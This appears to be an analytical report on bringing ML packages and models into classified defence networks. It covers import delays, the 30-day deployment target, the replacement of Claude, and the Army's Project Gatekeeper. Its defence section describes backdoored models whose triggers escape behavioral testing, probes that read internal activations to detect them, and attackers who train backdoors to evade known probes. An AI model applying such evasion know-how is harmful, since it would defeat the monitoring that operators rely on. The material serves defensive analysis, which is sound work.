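Inspecting the training data is no easier, because a poisoned example can look like an ordinary question and answer. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft says that reliable detection of data meant to attack AI models "remains an open research problem". It requires companies to invest in detection research, but lists as an open question whether that research will produce the necessary breakthroughs.

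### What other defenses cover

Since no scan is reliable enough alone, supporters of imports propose other measures. Each deals with a different threat.

| Measure | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model formats only | Code that runs when someone loads the weights | Backdoors in the weights, and malicious packages |
| Building from source on the high side | Tampering with the published compiled file | Malicious source code or build tools |
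| Behavioral testing before release | Faults that ordinary use brings out | Secret triggers and delayed actions |
| Few privileges and no route out | Theft over the network, and damage to other systems | False results, and damage to files the program may change |

Requiring safe formats is the easiest measure to justify. It removes a type of attack and takes little work, since most popular models already come in formats other than pickle and staff can convert many of the rest. A guard can enforce the rule automatically.

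Building from source guards against a compromised builder and gives reviewers readable code. Reading all of a large library is impractical, but a team could review just the changes between versions. Building from source does take more work, and the project's build script should run on a separate machine that can't reach classified data.

Behavioral testing is good at measuring how often a model fails in normal use. If a model completes 3,000 realistic tasks without a failure, its true failure rate on such tasks is probably below one in 1,000. This estimate assumes that later tasks will resemble the tested ones, but an attacker chooses a trigger that tests are unlikely to include. Testers on the high side can improve the tests by including real classified documents and local vocabulary, which low-side testers cannot do.

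Monitoring can continue after release with a probe, a simple program that reads a model's internal calculations while it works and looks for signs of the hidden behavior. In tests by Reese and colleagues, the best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They trained these probes on examples that included the trigger, which a real defender wouldn't have. Other probes, trained without the trigger, have scored above 0.99 on models built for such experiments, but attackers might train a backdoor to avoid a known probe. Probes also need access to the model's internal calculations, which a supplier of closed models may refuse.

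Limiting privileges is the only measure in the table that still helps when every check has failed. Staff can run an imported package under an account that can read only the data the package needs, write only to one folder, and open no network connections. The backdoored code in Bulut's experiment would then be unable to contact the attacker's address. A malicious package could still read that data and hide it in a chart or file that a researcher later exports, so those outputs need a separate review.

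These limits don't protect the accuracy of the work. An image classifier with a backdoor could ignore one type of vehicle, or a statistics library could slightly change a result, without breaking any rule about files or networks. A team can check important conclusions by repeating the analysis with software or a model from an unrelated supplier, because two independent backdoors are unlikely to produce the same wrong answer.

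## Whether imports can keep pace with machine-learning research

Machine-learning software changes quickly, and a package can be out of date by the time it has passed every check. How to shorten the delay depends on which step takes the most time. For example, a faster link will do little for a site where requests wait three weeks before anyone reads them.

### Where the time goes

The table divides an import into seven stages. Where it gives an assumption, the true figure surely varies a lot between sites.

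| Stage | What takes the time | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Working out the dependency closure and filling in a form | An hour or two | Assumption |
| Review | Someone decides whether the site should have the software | Two days | Assumption |
| Scanning | Malware scans and sandbox tests | 12 seconds for a typical small model; 5.6 hours for 2 TB | Experiment; calculation |
| Waiting to cross | The bundle stays on the low side until the next transfer | Half the interval between crossings, on average | Calculation |
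| Transfer | The file moves by diode, guard or courier | Seconds to a day | Laboratory tests and vendors' speeds |
| Publication | Staff check hashes and add files to the mirror | Under an hour | Assumption |
| Authorization | An official accepts the risk of running a new system | 64 days on average | DCSA's figure for contractors' classified systems |

The 64-day average is the only official measurement here, and it covers whole systems, so it applies when a team sets up a new platform. The team can usually add packages later under the same approval, though it may still need a security manager's permission for each one.

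The evidence on how long review takes is anecdotal. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* (March 2026) quotes Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, who called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. If that is typical, two days for review is very optimistic. Sonatype, a vendor, contrasts sites that have weekly transfers with sites that wait three months, but only as an illustration.

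### A model of the wait

Suppose review takes two days, reviews finish at random points in the week, files cross once a week, and the other stages take no time. A bundle then waits between zero and seven days to cross, or 3.5 days on average, so the average request takes 5.5 days.

Now suppose that one bundle in five lacks a dependency. The installation fails, staff add the missing file, and the corrected bundle crosses a week later. It has the same one-in-five chance of lacking something else, so the average number of extra crossings is:

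0.2 + 0.2² + 0.2³ + … = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

A quarter of a week is 1.75 days, which brings the average to 7.25 days. In general, if review takes *R* days, crossings are *T* days apart, and a share *p* of bundles fail:

average wait = *R* + *T*/2 + *T* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

The next table keeps review at two days and assumes that staff can always correct a bundle in time for the next crossing.

| Crossings | No errors | One bundle in five fails | Half of bundles fail |
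|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 2.5 days | 2.75 days | 3.5 days |
| Twice a week | 3.75 days | 4.6 days | 7.25 days |
| Weekly | 5.5 days | 7.25 days | 12.5 days |
| Every two weeks | 9 days | 12.5 days | 23 days |
| Monthly | 17 days | 24.5 days | 47 days |
| Quarterly | 47.5 days | 70 days | 138.5 days |

Mistakes cause little delay when crossings are frequent. A team that gets half its bundles wrong loses an average of one day if crossings are daily, but three months if they are quarterly. A team that makes many mistakes can therefore compensate by crossing more often. On average, a team that fails half the time but sends bundles across twice a week waits no longer than one that fails a fifth of the time and sends them weekly.

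Some requests take much longer than average. On the weekly schedule, one request in 25 needs at least two corrections. If such a request also just misses its first crossing, it takes 23 days.

Larger bundles fail more often. Suppose each package has a 4.4% chance of being missing or wrong, independently of the others. A bundle of five then fails about one time in five. In the earlier graph library example, only five of the 14 packages had to cross. If all 14 had, the bundle would have failed 47% of the time, and the average wait would have been almost 12 days. In practice, though, errors often occur together. Choosing Intel instead of Arm makes every compiled wheel in a bundle unusable, but staff can fix that with one change.

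### When reviewers are busy

A reviewer with a long queue can't keep to two days. A standard formula for queues, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer than others, gives the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review:

average time in review = 1 / (requests the reviewer can handle per week − requests arriving per week)

If a reviewer can handle ten requests a week and 6.5 arrive in an average week, each request spends 1/3.5 of a week, or two days, in review. At eight requests a week, review takes 3.5 days, at nine a full week, and at 9.5 two weeks. Between 6.5 and 9.5 requests a week, demand rises by less than half, but review takes seven times as long, even though the reviewer works just as fast.

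Real reviewers put urgent requests first and handle similar ones together, so the exact numbers will differ. But most queues lengthen sharply as demand approaches capacity, so imports that seem quick at a site with one research team could become much slower when a second arrives. The Defense Department's 2026 instruction makes this more likely, because it requires a detailed review of each non-trivial open-source component. If each of the 14 packages in the graph library needed this review, that request would take almost a week and a half of this reviewer's time.

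### How often the packages change

In 2025, PyTorch had a new feature version about once a quarter, and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and training models, had one roughly once a month. vLLM, a program that runs language models, had about 20 releases, or one every 18 days.

If a site starts importing each release as soon as it appears, the share of the time that its mirror has the latest version is roughly:

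1 − (import time / time between releases)

The share is zero when the import takes longer than the time between releases. The table applies this to three schedules, and one bundle in five fails in each.

| Package | Weekly crossing (7.25 days) | Weekly crossing, after a 14-day minimum age (21.25 days) | Monthly crossing (24.5 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 92% | 77% | 73% |
| Transformers | 76% | 29% | 18% |
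| vLLM | 60% | 0% | 0% |

Requiring a minimum age is a sensible precaution against malicious releases, but here the wait is nearly twice as long as the rest of the import. A site could apply the requirement only to projects with few users or unknown maintainers, and accept more risk from well-known projects.

Being one version behind often does no harm. Many researchers deliberately stay on an old version so they can repeat an experiment. The delay matters more when a new model has an architecture that older software can't load. A site can then wait weeks to run a checkpoint it already has, unless the supplier delivers the matching software with it.

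### The 30-day target

In its AI strategy memorandum of January 9, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to have the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release. According to the memorandum, the department can't work with models that are "months or years old". Meeting the deadline will be "a primary procurement criterion" for future models, so a company that delivers slowly could lose business.

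Transfers can be fast enough to meet the target. If testing and approval take two weeks and crossings are weekly, a model crosses by day 21 at the latest, and scanning and transferring a 2 TB checkpoint adds about a day. With monthly crossings, the same model would miss the deadline half the time. To meet the target, a site therefore needs crossings about every two weeks or a special delivery for each model.

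The memorandum also creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Among the areas where barriers need to be removed, the memorandum lists authorizations to operate, testing, certification, contracting and hiring. Most import rules are policies, not statutes, so in principle the board could waive many of them. It might have less power over rules from outside the department, such as those of the Committee on National Security Systems.

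The board is due to meet monthly. If staff discover an obstacle just after a meeting, the next meeting could come too late for a 30-day deadline. Waivers would help more if the board granted them in advance for a whole class of models.

### The argument over speed and review

The memorandum defends the target by calling military AI a race and asserting that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" here could mean that a model behaves as its users intend, or that the offices involved agree with each other. The memorandum gives no evidence for the comparison under either meaning.

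There is evidence that slow imports also create security risks. They leave published flaws unfixed and tempt people to use easier routes, such as the flash drives that spread the 2008 infection. These risks are good reasons to import security fixes quickly and make the approved route convenient. They are weaker reasons to deploy every new model within a month, since the previous model usually still works.

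Kane and Chaudhry (2026) argue for review in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. They support removing barriers, but think shortening evaluation to meet the deadline defeats its purpose. If nobody knows how a model fails, its operators learn not to trust it and stop using it. They add that the department went from one approved supplier on its most classified networks to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and facilities. The January memorandum called for initial demonstrations of its priority projects within six months, a deadline that Kane and Chaudhry report the department missed.

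Kane and Chaudhry are less fair to the June memorandum, NSPM-11, when they write that it mandates deployment of new models in a month. The memorandum calls for frontier models "without delay" but gives no number of days. They also object that it names no office responsible for assurance, though it does assign part of that work. The Secretary of War, acting through the director of the NSA, and the Director of National Intelligence have 120 days to submit standard test methods. The memorandum provides no money for the testing itself.

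How much a short deadline weakens a review depends on what the reviewers are looking for. Three months of testing could miss a hidden trigger as easily as three weeks would, so shortening the review loses little against that threat. But longer testing finds more ordinary failures. The earlier example was a test with 3,000 realistic tasks. If a person needs five minutes to check each answer, checking one model takes 250 hours. Five people could finish in about a week and a half.

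If five suppliers each release a model every two months, the checking takes 7,500 hours a year, or about four full-time staff, which is a small team by the department's standards. Each network with its own documents and uses would need some further tests, but the department could still remove most of the conflict between speed and ordinary testing by hiring enough testers. Kane and Chaudhry's complaint about evaluation capacity is therefore stronger than their complaint about the deadline.

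### ChatGPT's seven months to GenAI.mil

GenAI.mil, the department's portal for generative AI, handles unclassified work up to IL5, so its models don't have to be imported into a classified network. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, a month before the 30-day target was set.

OpenAI announced on February 9 that it was adding ChatGPT to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). On June 16, the company expected a launch in early July, according to Konkel and Kelley (2026) in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*. The service opened on August 31, about eight weeks later than expected and 203 days after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that the launch followed months of security testing. Nextgov, which also ran Tucker's article, dated the start of work on the military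 version to February, so engineering and contract terms may also explain some of the delay.

Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that ChatGPT Mil opened with chat, files, projects and custom versions of ChatGPT, and that the department said other features would follow. Grok joined the portal on the same day.

The department's 30-day rule covers the time from a model's public release to its deployment, so the 203 days don't show that the department broke it. OpenAI could have put a recent model into a service that took seven months to approve. Updating an approved service should also be faster than approving a new one, so the deployment times of the next few OpenAI models will be a better test of the target than the first.

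But the case shows that a delay can be long even when the classified boundary adds little to it. A weekly crossing would have added an average of 3.5 days to those 203.

### Replacing Claude on classified networks

The department's break with Anthropic is a test case for imports into its classified networks. Claude had been on those networks since late 2024, and until early 2026 it was the only large language model publicly known to run on them.

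| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 27 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider |
| May 1 | The department announces agreements with eight companies for IL6 and IL7 networks |
| August 27 | The six months end |
| September 10 | Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, puts the move at about 90% complete |
| October 5 | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's tools |

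Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026) reported the six-month limit, and Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's story. The deadline and that story are 39 days apart. This fits the "more than a month" in Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) better than the two months in 정's Korean report, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026).

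Accounts also differ on the reason for the delay. The Korean report attributes it to Claude's presence in several systems, while the headline in Qué! describes it as unexplained. The Korean explanation fits what a source close to Palantir, whose software hosted Claude on the secure networks, told Scientific American in March. The source said that swapping one model for another was simple, but that staff also had to disconnect Claude from each system built around it, and the replacement had to pass security reviews before it could enter a classified network.

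Michael said that all the work on Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence, had moved "months ago". Vincent reported that by September 10 its users had tried newer versions of ChatGPT and had found Grok faster. So both models had apparently reached Maven within 195 days of Hegseth's order, and probably well before that. Michael didn't say which versions or when each arrived, so these remarks don't show whether either met the 30-day target. OpenAI's o3 was in classified use at Los Alamos a little over four months after its public release, but that was before the target applied.

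Michael didn't say whether the 90% figure counted systems, users or tasks. It measures how much had left Anthropic, so an office that stopped using AI for a task could count as having moved. Still, in roughly seven months the department replaced a model that its intelligence analysts relied on. It did so under direct orders and with its most senior officials watching, advantages that an ordinary request for a software package doesn't have.

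### Project Gatekeeper

The Army is trying to shorten the approval process itself. Its Project Gatekeeper went live on October 23, 2026, according to *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models* (Mitchell, 2026). Software companies normally need an authority to operate, which often takes months to get. With Gatekeeper, a company submits its code to the Army's development platform, which tests it against Army standards in an isolated environment and returns results almost immediately. The company can do this before the Army asks for bids, so its product may already have passed when a contract comes.

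Gabe Chiulli, the Army's acting chief information officer, wants companies to be able to log in, submit code and get a "green check mark" within minutes. For now, only companies with a Defense Department identity card can use the system. The Army plans to open it to the wider public through Login.gov, the government's general sign-in service. It also plans to add frontier AI models that would combine the security reports and help decide which flaws to fix first.

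David Wright, the chief architect of the Army's software center, said the aim was to make the process more accessible without reducing security requirements. The early feedback could save a lot of time, because a company can correct a fault the same day instead of learning about it at the end of a long assessment. But an attacker with an account could use the same feedback to revise malicious code until it passed. Australia advises withholding feedback from a guard's low-side users because of this risk. Opening Gatekeeper to the public would increase the risk, unless the Army limits how much detail it returns or watches for accounts that submit many versions of suspicious code.

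Gatekeeper also suits companies better than researchers. A company that wants an Army contract has a reason to submit its code and fix any flaws the tests find. Nobody has the same reason to do this for a free Python library whose maintainers may not know that the Army uses it. A research team could perhaps submit the library, but would then have to either persuade the maintainers to fix any flaws or keep its own modified copy.

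Fully automating review would still leave the delay from scheduled crossings. In the waiting-time model, cutting review from two days to a few minutes reduces the average wait on a weekly schedule only from 7.25 days to 5.25. With daily crossings as well, the average falls to 18 hours, so the two improvements save much more time together than either does alone. An automated link such as the one DISA approved for Citadel could make daily crossings practical.

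### Running models and doing research on them

A network that only runs finished models can probably keep up. It needs few imports, and staff can plan for them because the supplier knows its release date and can prepare the weights, serving software and test results together. Waiting a week for a crossing uses less than a quarter of the department's 30-day target. If each supplier releases a model every two months and the department takes the full 30 days, users on the high side will have each supplier's newest model half the time.

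Research is harder to schedule, because the result of one experiment often determines which software the next one needs. Suppose a project uses 20 packages, and the researcher discovers the need for each only after trying the one before. With weekly crossings and an empty mirror, the waits would add up to 145 days. A mirror that already holds most of the packages changes this completely:

| Share of packages already on the mirror | Weekly crossings | Daily crossings |
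|---|---|---|
| None | 145 days | 55 days |
| 90% | 14.5 days | 5.5 days |
| 95% | 7.25 days | 2.75 days |

Raising the share from 90% to 95% halves the total wait, whatever the schedule. A site can do this without new hardware by studying what researchers on the low side install and importing it before anyone asks. The drawback is that somebody has to review all the extra code, which may never be used.

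Researchers can do other work while they wait, so the loss is smaller than these totals. But some will use an older method whose software is already on the mirror and never request the better one. A log of requests wouldn't record that loss, so a site with short recorded waits could still be holding its researchers back.

Teams that fine-tune an imported model need fewer imports. If a team tries one new method a month and requests all its packages together, it waits about a week each time, which is tolerable. The automated research that the SL5 draft expects would need far more. An AI system that can run an experiment in an hour could run 174 in the time an average package takes to arrive on the weekly schedule. It might write its own substitute for a small tool, but a new version of PyTorch or vLLM would be much harder to replace.

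The January memorandum gives vendors and officials 30 days to deploy a model, and gives anyone in the department who refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office seven days to justify the refusal. It sets no deadline for software packages, so a researcher could wait months for a plotting library even if both deadlines are met.
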